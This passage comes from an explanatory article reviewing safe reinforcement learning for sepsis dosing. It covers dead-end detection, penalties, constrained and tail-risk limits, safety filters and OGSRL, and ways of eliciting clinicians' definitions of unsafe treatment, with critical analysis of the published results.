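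### The sepsis experiment

The team used data from 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and used the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as treatments. One network compressed the patient's history, including the last treatment, into a state. A second estimated Q_D. A third estimated Q_R, the highest achievable probability of recovery, using a reward of +1 for recovery. In theory Q_R equals 1 + Q_D when every patient dies or recovers, so the third network is mainly useful as a check on the second.

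The team red-flagged a treatment when its Q_D was −0.25 or lower and its Q_R was 0.75 or lower. A red flag means an estimated risk of death of at least 25% under the best later care, a threshold far below the certain death of a dead end. For states, the team applied the same thresholds to the median values of the 25 treatments, so a flagged state could still have a good treatment available, unlike a true dead end.

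Among test patients who died, 12.2% of the treatments given 24 hours before the end of the record had a red flag, compared with 0.6% among survivors. The gap was wider for long runs of flags, since about a third of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

The team also followed 151 patients from 24 hours before their first flag, red or yellow (a looser warning), to 16 hours after it. The 77 who survived and the 74 who died had similar SOFA scores and estimated risks beforehand, but their conditions then diverged. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, at about the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors, and the networks rated other treatments as safer than the ones given.

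Doctors give more drugs to patients who are getting worse, so the comparison can't show whether treatment pushed some patients into dead ends, as the paper suggests it may have. The paper's claim that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival is therefore too strong.

The definition of death is a more awkward problem. For patients who died, the team counted the last point in the record as death, even if doctors had disconnected life support or the patient had asked to stop treatment. In one of the paper's three cases, the family asked for comfort care and the patient died shortly afterwards. That may have been the right decision, but the record can't show that no treatment would have worked. If doctors withdrew care because of such flags, the resulting deaths would enter later records as evidence that the flags were correct. Fatemi and colleagues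 say that nobody should use the method by itself to deny patients treatment. They also acknowledge that they had not tested it at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the treatments it flagged.

### Later uses and criticisms

*Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach on 7,792 patients with septic shock, 24.7% of whom died. It set the threshold for flagging a treatment at an estimated risk of 16%. The table gives the share of treatments each study flagged.

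| Hours before end of record | Fatemi and colleagues: died | Fatemi and colleagues: survived | Yang and colleagues: died | Yang and colleagues: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 29.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern is similar, but the records came from the same Boston hospital, so this isn't the outside test that the original lacked. Both methods also missed most of the patients who died, even four hours before death. Yang and colleagues describe one patient who received a high vasopressor dose, deteriorated rapidly and then triggered the alarm, which they take as a sign that the method can detect risky treatment. But doctors gave that dose because the patient's blood pressure was falling, so the illness could explain the deterioration just as well.

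Killian and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2021 paper, argue that its method is too optimistic because it uses a single average for each treatment. Their version estimates a distribution of outcomes and uses *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. It also lowers its estimates for treatments that are rare in the data. On a newer set of 6,188 sepsis patients, it raised warnings an average of about ten hours earlier than the original method. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original method.

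The ranking improves substantially, but probably not because of a more cautious attitude to risk. The measure looks only at the worst 10% of outcomes. When the only outcomes are death and recovery, a 4% death rate means that deaths make up 40% of that worst tenth, and at any death rate of 10% or more they make up all of it. The measure therefore magnifies small risks but can't distinguish large ones, so with exact probabilities it wouldn't rank patients any better. In the paper's own comparison, marking down rare treatments raised the original method's AUC to 0.77 with no change in how it treated risk, which also suggests that the improvement comes from better estimation. The earlier warnings are less impressive than they sound, because survivors were also flagged earlier, by a similar margin.

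Outside medicine, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, use dead ends to make safety limits less restrictive. They argue that many methods become too cautious because they judge a state's safety by what the task policy would do there, and that policy may be bad at recovering from danger. Their method trains a separate policy only to avoid harm and judges each state by how well that policy can avoid harm from there, so the task policy can still enter a risky state if it is possible to return to safety.

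## Ways of building a safety limit into a policy

A simple rule for the 70 kg patient is that norepinephrine must not change by more than 0.2 µg/kg/min from one decision to the next. A designer first turns the rule into a *cost*, c(s, a), which is separate from the reward and equals 1 if dose *a* in state *s* breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The designer can then use the cost in four ways, which permit very different treatment: subtract it from the reward, cap its average, cap it among the worst-affected patients, or block every dose whose cost is 1.

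### A penalty in the reward

The simplest form subtracts a multiple of the cost at every step:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − β c(s, a),

where β is the penalty for one violation. The learning algorithm needs no other change.

A policy trained with a penalty can still break the rule if the predicted benefit is large enough. Suppose survival is worth +100, death is worth −100, and the penalty β is 30. Without discounting, a patient whose chance of survival is p has a value of 200p − 100, so each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points. The policy therefore breaks the rule whenever the forbidden dose is predicted to raise survival by more than 15 percentage points. If a slow increase in dose gives 70% survival and a forbidden jump gives 86%, the slow increase is worth 40 and the jump is worth 72 − 30 = 42, so the policy chooses the jump.

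If the prediction is right, the jump may be justified. But a prediction error can also outweigh the penalty. In the earlier example of a rare dose with ten recorded patients and a true survival rate of 70%, there is about a 3% chance that all ten survived. The rare dose would then look 20 points better than common doses with 80% survival, and the policy would choose it despite the penalty, even though it actually lowers survival. If each of the AI Clinician's 750 states had one such dose, this would happen in about 21 of them.

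Certain survival earns the policy only 200 more in reward than certain death, so with a penalty above 200, the policy would let a patient die rather than break the rule once. With a smaller penalty, the designer has no guarantee about how often the policy will break the rule, and finds out only after training.

### A ceiling on average cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the designer set the frequency instead of the price. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward of ordinary reinforcement learning, plus one or more costs, each with a ceiling. The task is to

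maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ,

where V_r is the expected total reward of policy π, V_c is its expected cost, either in total or per step, and κ is the ceiling.

The usual way to solve this is the *Lagrangian method*, which adjusts a penalty during training. The algorithm maximises V_r − λ(V_c − κ) and updates the multiplier λ after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c − κ)),

where η is a small step size. While violations are above the ceiling, λ rises and each violation becomes more expensive. When they are below it, λ falls. Training should settle either at the ceiling or, if the best policy complies anyway, at λ = 0.

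The finished policy still trades violations against survival, with λ as the weight on violations. It breaks the rule where the predicted gain in survival is largest, which includes the cases where the prediction is most over-optimistic. The ceiling on violations holds only to the extent that the model predicts them correctly.

Even with perfect predictions, the ceiling limits only an average. Suppose κ is 0.10 per step and each patient's treatment has ten steps. The policy averages 0.10 whether it breaks the rule once for every patient or at every step for one patient in ten. A cost of 0 or 1 also treats a change of 0.21 µg/kg/min the same as one of 0.786, although a cost that grows with the size of the breach would fix that.

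*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tested policies trained with the Lagrangian method on simulated versions of 70 sepsis patients. A single policy for all patients, acting at fixed times, kept lactate below 4.0 mmol/L for 89% of the time on average, but roughly one patient in ten must have had high lactate for almost the whole simulation. This follows from the standard deviation across patients, which was 29 percentage points. With an average of 89%, the largest possible standard deviation is about 31 points, which occurs only if every patient is under the limit either all the time or never.

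### A ceiling based on sepsis guidelines

In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (April 2026) applied an average ceiling to sepsis dosing. They used 15,415 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with nine dose combinations and a decision every four hours. The paper is mainly about missing data. Doctors order more tests and write more notes when a patient is getting worse, so the pattern of what they record is itself informative. The team compared a description of the patient based on measurements alone with one that also used clinical notes and their timing.

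The cost was 1 whenever a dose broke a rule drawn from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, such as giving high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluid or continuing aggressive fluids after the patient had stabilised. The limit on the average cost per step was 0.10. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death.

| Policy | Guideline violations | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
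| Unconstrained, measurements only | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Unconstrained, full description | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Constrained, measurements only | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Constrained, full description | 5.3% | 0.662 |

The constraint cut violations by more than half in both cases. It lowered estimated value by 0.009 and 0.017, or 14% and 11% of the policies' apparent advantage over clinicians. The fuller description also reduced violations from 18.2% to 13.1% without the constraint. This fits the earlier finding that some dangerous steps come from facts missing from the state.

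The drop in violations is much more certain than the small loss of value, because counting violations requires only the recommended doses and the records. In the paper's main results, the unconstrained policy that uses only measurements has a value of 0.574 instead of 0.591, a difference as large as the bigger of the two losses. The clinicians' value also looks too low, because with 13.2% mortality, γ = 0.99 and at most 18 steps, the average discounted reward in the records should be at least 0.59.

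It is also odd that both constrained policies finished well below the 10% ceiling, because under the Lagrangian method λ should then fall and violations should rise back towards 10%. A fixed λ, or training that stopped before λ had settled, would explain this. If so, the experiment shows the effect of a large penalty more than the effect of a ceiling.

A violation rate of 5.3%, compared with 7.9% for clinicians, does not make the policy safer than they are. The evidence for giving fluids first is weak, and some of the clinicians' violations may have been sensible exceptions. The policy may break the rules for different patients and with less reason.

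### A limit on the worst cases

A tail-risk limit applies to the patients who fare worst. It uses the conditional value at risk described earlier, this time for cost. Let C be the share of a patient's steps that break the rule. The limit is

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α } ≤ d.

With α = 0.10, this caps the average of C among the worst tenth of patients. A *probability limit* is stricter because it caps the share of patients who have any violation. The table shows how each limit applies to the two patterns that the average ceiling doesn't distinguish.

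| Limit | Every patient: one violation in ten steps | One patient in ten: a violation at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Average of C at most 0.10 | passes | passes |
| Average of C in the worst tenth at most 0.20 | passes | fails |
| At most 5% of patients with any violation | fails | fails |
| No violation at any step | fails | fails |

The tail limit still applies to an average, but over fewer patients. A limit of 0.20 on the worst tenth allows 2% of all patients to have a violation at every step, provided that nobody else has any. The tail average is also harder to estimate because it is based on fewer patients. In a test set of 2,160, the worst tenth contains 216 patients and the worst 1% contains about 22. The estimate also depends on the model's predictions in the cases where records are usually least complete.

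### A filter on each dose

A *safety filter* checks every dose before it reaches the patient. If A(s) is the set of doses that break no rule in state s, the filter passes any proposed dose in A(s) and replaces any other with the nearest one that is. For the limit on dose changes, this is

filtered dose = min(max(proposed, previous − 0.2), previous + 0.2).

If the patient is on 0.10 µg/kg/min and the policy proposes 0.786, the limit lowers the proposed dose to 0.30. Hospital infusion pumps already use simpler dose limits. At a soft limit, the nurse has to confirm an unusual dose, and at a hard limit, the pump won't accept it.

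A filter gives the strongest guarantee of the four forms. It blocks every dose that breaks the rule, however bad the policy's predictions are, and engineers can test it without testing the policy. The guarantee holds only if the filter works and has the right information, such as the dose the pump is actually giving.

A safety filter enforces only the rule it is given. If the rule only limits the size of each dose change, a series of permitted reductions can take norepinephrine to zero while the patient's blood pressure falls. A filter that protects the pressure itself has to predict how the patient will respond to each dose, so it is only as reliable as that prediction. Control barrier functions, which surgical robots use to keep instruments out of forbidden regions, depend on a model in the same way.

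Under this rule, a policy with four-hour steps would need four decisions to take a patient from 0.10 to 0.786, with 12 hours between the first and the last. A nurse watching the pressure could safely do it in far less time. The rule should therefore limit the change over every few minutes. Such a policy can't express that limit, but a pump can.

Coarse dose levels cause a worse problem. If the filter can choose only among the five levels that Jia and colleagues studied, it can never move a patient off the top level, because every lower level is more than 0.2 µg/kg/min away. The filter therefore has to be able to choose intermediate doses.

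Designers should also train the policy with the filter in place. Otherwise its estimated value will be based on doses that the filter would block. For example, a policy might delay treatment because its training allowed it to raise the dose sharply later, which the filter would then prevent.

### OGSRL and the limits of the records

A penalty or a ceiling depends on predicted harm, and the predictions are poor where there are few records. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method, OGSRL, that adds a second kind of limit by keeping the policy in regions that the records cover.

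Earlier methods mark down rare doses. But a series of common doses can still lead to a condition that few recorded patients were ever in. OGSRL therefore judges the state and the dose together. A classifier ĝ gives 0 if the pair lies in a well-recorded region and 1 if it lies outside. The policy must then

maximise V_r subject to V_ĝ ≤ κ_g and V_c ≤ κ_c.

Here V_ĝ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the region. The physiological cost c has two parts, one for oxygen saturation below 92% and one for urine output below 0.5 mL/kg/hour (35 mL/hour for the 70 kg patient). This cost is meant for treatments that are common in the records but still unsafe.

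Both limits cap an average, but the cap on steps outside the region can be set very low. If the expected number of steps outside is at most 0.05, at most 5% of patients can ever leave the region. The earlier cap of 0.10 per step does not guarantee that few patients have a violation, because over ten steps it allows an average of one per patient.

The physiological measures used as limits must be chosen carefully, because the AI Clinician's designers rejected similar short-term measures as rewards. Setting a minimum for a measure is less risky than rewarding it, because the policy gains nothing by exceeding the minimum. But a minimum could still lead the policy to give extra fluid to a patient whose kidneys are failing.

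The team tested OGSRL on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, using a simulator that predicts each next state from similar past cases. The physiological ceilings weren't enough by themselves. With only those, the policy's doses almost never matched the doctors', and its vasopressor dose changed nearly twelve times as much between steps as theirs (50.5 against 4.34 on the paper's index). With both limits, the policy scored 4.34, the same as the doctors. The index is an average, though, so a policy with that score could still make occasional large jumps of the kind Jia and colleagues found.

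The state is a more serious weakness. Its 13 features include oxygen saturation, urine output and level of consciousness, but neither blood pressure nor lactate, so the classifier can't detect that a vasopressor dose is unusual for a patient's blood pressure. The main result, a predicted mortality of 1.38% against 6.32% under standard care, also comes from the simulator, and its reliability is a separate question.

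OGSRL comes with a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, the true costs stay under their ceilings and the reward is close to the best possible in the region. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the current state and dose, which leaves no room for hidden reasons behind the doctors' choices.
- The density of records varies smoothly and stays above a fixed minimum throughout the region. Yan and colleagues call this minimum a strong assumption in general but reasonable here.
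- The classifier draws its boundary with a polynomial of high enough degree, tuned so that the boundary lies inside the true region.
- The reward and cost functions are known, or the records are good enough to learn them.
- The designer tightens the ceilings by more than the possible error in the predicted costs.

The last assumption is very hard to meet. If H is the number of steps for which the policy stays in the region, one part of the error bound is

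γ^(H+1) (2 − γ) c_max / (1 − γ)²,

where c_max is the largest cost of one step. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps, about the length of the recorded treatments, this is 82 times the largest total cost any policy could have. No ceiling can be tightened that much. A smaller γ shrinks the term, but the argument that patients rarely leave the region needs γ close to 1.

If treatment ended after H steps, this term would disappear. A second term would remain, which depends on how finely the records can be smoothed. With 13 state features and two doses, halving the width of the smoothing while keeping that term the same would require about 268 million (2²⁸) times as many records. The experiments also used a different classifier and patient model from those in the proofs. The case for OGSRL therefore rests on its simulation results for now.

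Yan and colleagues apply their limits during training because they consider real-time correction infeasible in medical treatment. This claim is doubtful for a dose set every four hours. A filter could also check OGSRL's doses, and the filter's guarantee wouldn't depend on any of these assumptions.

### Harm between decisions

Most of these limits are checked against the patient's condition only when the policy makes a decision. But a patient's blood pressure can be acceptable at hours 4 and 8 and still collapse in between.

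The MedGym team addressed this in another paper from June 2026. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, require that

Pr(the patient's state is safe at every time from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − α.

The policy chooses both the treatment and the time of the next decision, up to a maximum of K decisions. Nobody can check every instant in advance, so the method uses a stricter test at each decision:

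g(x) + L × D(x, Δt) ≤ 0.

The state x is safe when g(x) is zero or less. D bounds how far the state can move in the time Δt before the next decision, and L is the most that g can change per unit of movement.

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure must stay at or above 60 mm Hg and can fall by at most 2 mm Hg an hour. If the next check is in four hours, her pressure now has to be at least 68. If it is in one hour, 62 is enough. At 66 mm Hg she is safe now, but the policy has to schedule a check within three hours or change her treatment.

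The proof requires a valid bound on the patient's movement under each treatment and on the total effect of unpredictable disturbances. The probability that the bound fails at each decision must be at most α/(2K), or about 0.3% for α = 0.05 and K = 8 decisions. A loose bound preserves the guarantee but requires wider margins or more frequent checks.

The experiments used a simulator built from one MIMIC-III patient's data, with a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L and eight decisions. The table gives the percentage of simulated treatments that met the paper's safety criterion.

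| Learning algorithm | Equal spacing | Adaptive timing |
|---|---|---|
| CPO (constrained) | 0.6% | 100% |
| PCPO (constrained) | 4.6% | 99.6% |
| SAC (unconstrained) | 0% | 25.8% |
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 0.2% | 3.2% |

Timing made a very large difference for this patient, but only when combined with a constraint. The comparison doesn't separate harm that occurs between decisions from harm at the decisions themselves, so part of the gain may come from treating her at better times. The tests also used a constant safety margin instead of the bound in the proof.

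The MedGym results, from 70 simulated patients, are less encouraging. Adaptive timing left the share of time under the lactate limit almost unchanged for the shared policy (89.2% to 89.4%) and lowered it slightly for policies trained on groups of similar patients (91.5% to 88.4%) and on individuals (97.5% to 96.0%). These results don't contradict the proof, because those policies chose their times by a different method, but they suggest that adaptive timing isn't safer by itself.

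### Individual tolerance

Any fixed limit will be too loose for some patients and too strict for others. A pressure that a healthy younger person tolerates may harm someone with long-standing high blood pressure, and a patient who responds weakly to norepinephrine may need a dose that would be excessive for most people.

MedGym offers some evidence of how differently patients respond to treatment. With fixed timing, policies trained on the individual patient had an average SOFA score of 6.41, compared with 7.23 for policies trained on similar patients and 7.96 for the shared policy. The individual policies also kept lactate under the limit for longer. But each of them learned from a simulator fitted to that patient's whole record, which no doctor has during treatment. Wang and colleagues treat them as a benchmark for other methods. They personalised only the policy and used the same limit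 for everyone, so the experiment does not show that patients need different limits.

A safety limit can vary with the patient's state, so it can allow for age, weight or chronic illness if the state records them. The sepsis guideline's blood pressure target already depends on age. Some limits also need less adjustment than others. For example, norepinephrine wears off quickly in everyone, so a limit on sudden changes in its dose needs less adjustment than a limit on the total dose.

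Learning each patient's limits from data would bring back the estimation errors that the limits are supposed to guard against. In a MedGym test on ten patients, one algorithm that learned from fixed records kept lactate under the limit 84% of the time with individual data and 89% with data from similar patients. A more cautious algorithm did better with individual data, keeping lactate under the limit 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% with data from similar patients. A sensible compromise is a wide outer limit that the policy can never cross and a narrower inner limit that the patient's doctor can change.

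### When every action breaks a limit

Suppose three rules forbid a policy from giving more fluid when oxygen saturation is below 92%, raising norepinephrine above 1.0 µg/kg/min, or leaving a mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg untreated. A patient has a saturation of 88% and a mean arterial pressure of 50 mm Hg, and she is already receiving norepinephrine at 1.0 µg/kg/min. Giving more fluid breaks the first rule, raising norepinephrine breaks the second, and doing neither breaks the third.

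When a patient has no safe dose, a penalty still selects the dose with the highest estimated value after penalties, but that choice depends on penalty weights nobody set with this patient in mind. A ceiling on average violations can fail for more patients. If unavoidable violations exceed the ceiling, no policy can meet it, and λ, the weight on violations, keeps rising. Survival then counts for less and less relative to violations, even for patients who do have a safe option.

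If a filter rules out every dose, its designers need to have decided beforehand what the pump will do. Stopping is a natural response to a fault in many machines, but stopping the pump could kill this patient within minutes. Holding the current dose is usually better, but it leaves her pressure at 50.

Designers can make these conflicts rarer by blocking any dose that would probably leave no permitted dose at the next step. They can rank the limits to handle the conflicts that remain. The filter first finds the doses that break the most important limit least, then picks the one among them that breaks the next limit least. If the limit on low pressure ranks first, the filter raises norepinephrine above 1.0. Under a strict ranking, a tiny improvement in pressure would justify any dose, so the top limit needs a margin within which small differences don't count.

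Conflicting limits are easier to handle in an advisory policy, which can recommend nothing, show the doctor which limits conflict, and let her decide. A pump that acts alone needs the limits ranked in advance and an alarm that brings someone to the bedside before the held dose does harm.

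## Asking clinicians to state what is unsafe

A penalty, a ceiling or a filter can only enforce a limit that someone has already chosen. *SAFE_DTx*, a framework for treatments delivered by software, requires medical experts to define the limits for each clinical field before a system is used. *Elicitation* is a structured way of getting those judgements from the experts.

Clinicians who disagree about the best treatment often agree about what is dangerous. The University of York's account of its work on the AI Clinician gives fluids as an example. Doctors don't know the ideal dose for a given patient, but they recognise that more fluid harms a patient who already has too much. A policy needs a numerical limit, though, and doctors may disagree about how many litres is too much.

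### From a worry to a measurable limit

For the hypothetical 70 kg patient's norepinephrine pump, the organisers first choose the clinicians. They need nurses as well as doctors, because doctors in intensive care usually set a blood pressure target and leave the exact dose to the nurse (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Some of the group should have had no part in building the policy, because its designers have a reason to prefer limits that it already meets.

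The group then follows the drug from prescription to vein, including when a syringe runs out or the patient goes to a scanner. At each point the organisers ask what would happen if the dose were missing, too high, too low, too late or too sudden. Safety engineers use prompts like these because people asked only to name dangers tend to stop at the familiar ones. Each hazard listed should include both a cause and a harm, such as "the dose falls to zero in one step and the patient's blood pressure collapses".

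A computer can't check a clinician's statement of what is unsafe until it includes a quantity, a cut-off, a time window and any exceptions. For example, the sedation policy in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* caps propofol at 100 µg/kg/min and any change at 20 µg/kg/min per five-minute interval, with lower caps for ketamine. Yan and colleagues built their limits from variables that were readily available in the records, and a hazard without such a variable can easily be left out. The organisers should record such hazards too, since people at the bedside will have to watch for them.

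To set the cut-offs, each clinician first writes down a number and a reason alone, so that a senior colleague's answer doesn't sway the others. The organisers keep every answer, apply the proposed limit to old records and show the group which patients it flags. If it flags many patients whose care looks sensible, the cut-off or the exceptions need more work. Finally, clinicians who took no part in setting the limit judge unlabelled cases on both sides of it.

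### Panels, Delphi rounds and probabilities

Organisers can put the question in several ways, and each produces a different kind of answer.

| Method | Typical question | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Which treatments should this policy never give? | A rule |
| Delphi rounds | What is the largest change you would allow, now that you have seen the group's answers? | A threshold, with the spread of answers |
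| Structured probability elicitation | Of 100 patients like this one, how many would the change harm? | A probability distribution |

When a panel meets and argues, exceptions come up quickly, but confident speakers get more weight. In a Delphi process, participants answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again.

Prescott and colleagues describe how a 69-person committee voted on statements for the 2026 sepsis guideline. A statement passed if at least 75% of eligible members responded and at least 80% agreed. If it failed, the committee could revise it in response to comments and vote up to twice more. With all 69 voting, 56 have to agree, so a statement can pass with 13 people against it. Revision can improve a statement, but it can also win votes by making the wording vaguer. For example, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's list of recommendations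 suggests adding a second drug, vasopressin, for patients on "escalating doses" of norepinephrine, without giving a number.

The committee also graded each recommendation as strong or conditional. A strong recommendation suits nearly all patients in the situation it describes. A conditional one leaves room for exceptions, and the committee warns that it is less suitable for rigid performance measures or enforcement. The advice to give fluid before a vasopressor is conditional, and the committee adds that some patients in unstable shock may need both at once. Liang and colleagues used an average ceiling for a version of this rule, which still lets a policy make exceptions. A filter that enforced the rule strictly could delay treatment for the patients in most danger.

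When there was too little evidence for a recommendation, the committee sometimes reported what its own members do. For methylene blue, a rescue treatment for shock, 69% of members never or almost never use it, 23% sometimes do, and the rest usually or almost always do. These figures show how much doctors' habits vary, not how likely the drug is to help.

Structured probability elicitation asks clinicians directly how likely an action is to cause harm. Suppose two doctors both say that norepinephrine should rise by at most 0.2 µg/kg/min in one step. One expects a rise of that size to cause dangerously high blood pressure in 3% of patients and accepts that risk. The other expects 9% and accepts that. They set the same limit but disagree about how risky the step is and how much risk is acceptable. Asking each doctor to predict the risk at several step sizes can separate these two disagreements.

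| Rise in one step (µg/kg/min) | First doctor | Second doctor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 9% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 20% |

If the hospital accepts a 5% risk, a straight line between the averages gives a limit of about 0.18. At 2%, the limit drops to about 0.11, and nobody has to question the doctors again. In a full exercise, each doctor also gives a range around each estimate, and some versions give more weight to doctors who do well on test questions with known answers. This takes time, and doctors may be poor at estimating the risk of events they have rarely seen.

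### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

The most detailed example for a sepsis policy is the 2022 safety study by Festor and colleagues. It followed AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine learning. The team chose hazards that represent too much or too little of each drug, then refined them with expert clinicians over several rounds. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Both are in mm Hg. Fluid balance is the fluid a patient has received minus the fluid lost.

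| Hazard | Condition | Decision points at risk | Unsafe decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low pressure left untreated | MAP below 55, no vasopressor, at most 20 mL/hour of fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B. Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95, vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. Too little fluid | MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5, no fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
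| D. Too much fluid | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, fluid balance above 10 litres, more than 240 mL/hour of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The cut-offs are deliberately extreme. Giving 200 mL an hour to a patient already overloaded by 10 litres doesn't trigger hazard D, although the original AI Clinician put that rate in its top fluid band. Hazards C and D also depend on central venous pressure, which the team calls a poor proxy for fluid volume but the closest one in the data. The 2026 guideline suggests using dynamic measures, such as the response to raising the patient's legs, to guide fluids rather than static measures alone.

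The list also has gaps. The team names some, including extra fluid for patients with heart failure. More surprisingly, the list omits sudden vasopressor changes, even though Jia, a co-author, led the 2020 study of them. Asking only about overdosing and underdosing makes it easy to miss hazards that depend on timing.

The article's contributor note lists two of its authors, Gordon and Komorowski, as providing the clinical expertise. Komorowski had led the original AI Clinician work, so the study was not an independent check of that system's safety. The main article doesn't report how much the clinicians agreed on each cut-off.

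### The penalty and its effect

The team then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. As in the earlier example, a predicted gain of more than 15 percentage points in survival would outweigh this penalty. In its account, the University of York calls the hazardous decisions "unquestionably dangerous", which suggests a much larger penalty. But the team found by trial and error that it took 30 points to change the policy, so the number doesn't measure how bad anyone thinks the hazards are.

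| | Hazardous decisions | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 90 |

The clinicians' counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than their reported total. A decision that met two conditions would count twice in that sum, but overlap is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Hazards A and C require low pressure and hazards B and D exclude it, so overlap can occur only within each pair. Hazard C has 356 decisions, so at least 644 decisions would have to meet both B and D, more than a fifth of all those under B. A difference of exactly 1,000 looks more like an arithmetic error. With 22,489 as the clinicians' total, the original policy made 11% fewer hazardous decisions than they did and the retrained one 16% fewer, instead of 7% and 12%.

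Retraining removed 1,150 (5.7%) of the original policy's hazardous recommendations. This is a small reduction for decisions that the clinicians considered obviously wrong, and the team measured it on the training data, not on new patients. The policy's design may partly explain why the reduction was so small. If the retrained version kept the original 750 patient groups, a patient whose pressure was much lower than her group's average still got the group's dose. A filter that checked each patient's own measurements would have blocked all 18,929 remaining hazardous recommendations.

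### Low blood pressure left untreated

Hazard A makes up 73% of the doctors' reported total, so the comparison between doctors and the AI Clinician depends heavily on it. If doctors had a good reason for one in ten of their Hazard A decisions, their total would fall to about 19,900, below the original policy's 20,079. The policy's total would fall too if it had left the same patients untreated, but the published totals don't show whether it did.

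Taken at face value, 53.7% means that doctors failed to treat very low blood pressure more than half the time. The pressure cut-off probably doesn't explain this rate, because a pressure below 55 is under the guideline's target at any age.

The study includes hazard A because *sustained* low pressure damages organs, but the condition doesn't require the pressure to stay low, so a brief dip or a faulty reading can meet it. The figure also counts decision points, so one patient with persistently low pressure can contribute several.

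The condition also leaves out context. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated when the patient had a low SOFA score and low lactate, and Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data despite their efforts to exclude them. Doctors can also raise blood pressure by reducing sedation, which the condition doesn't include, but this probably explains few of the cases because the untreated patients were less likely to be sedated.

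Missing context and the lack of a time condition therefore seem more likely explanations than widespread error. The pattern doesn't rule out error, since busy staff may also check patients less often when they are less ill. Independent doctors could settle much of this by reading the full charts of 200 randomly chosen cases, enough to estimate the share of real mistakes to within about 7 percentage points.

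The other hazards have similar exceptions. Festor and colleagues note that some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, so correct treatment for these patients would count as unsafe under hazard B.

### The claim that safety cost little performance

The study concludes that the expected trade-off between safety and performance is "not really apparent" in its results. The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, but the study notes that the two numbers use different rewards, because only the second includes penalties. Penalties alone could account for the drop, since a patient with eighteen decisions, each with the retrained policy's 1.9% hazard rate, would lose about 10 points on average even with the same chance of survival.

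The larger problem is that the values aren't believable. Without discounting, the original policy's value of 99.5 means that 99.75% of patients survive, and the clinicians' value of 0 means that half die. In other studies of the same hospital's records, 13.2% of a group with sepsis died, as did 24.7% of a group with septic shock. The estimate puts the original policy close to perfect survival and the clinicians far below their real results, so it can't be trusted to detect a small loss from retraining.

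The retrained policy also made only slightly fewer hazardous recommendations than the original, so its performance had little opportunity to fall. Removing all the hazardous recommendations might reduce performance more, or it might save lives if the hazards are real, but the study doesn't show which.

### Testing the labels on other doctors

The same research group later tested its idea of "unsafe" on doctors who hadn't set the definitions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes six simulated sepsis patients designed by the team's three doctors. Each patient had a safe and an unsafe version of an AI recommendation, with the unsafe version recommending far too much or too little of a drug. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. These doctors came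 from a critical care research group at the team's own university, so they may have shared the team's habits.

In the full experiment, which Festor and colleagues reported in 2025, 38 intensive-care doctors each saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. They said whether they would stop each one if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44), so about two in five of the recommendations they would stop were labelled safe.

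The question was meant to separate disagreement from danger, but doctors may still have blocked some of the 44 only because they preferred a different dose. Even so, the result shows that labels almost everyone accepts in a pilot can look much less clear to a doctor responsible for the patient. The cases were also deliberately extreme. Nagendran and colleagues call the line between safe and unsafe an arbitrary boundary on a continuous scale, and they expect many doctors to be uneasy about recommendations just on the safe side of it.

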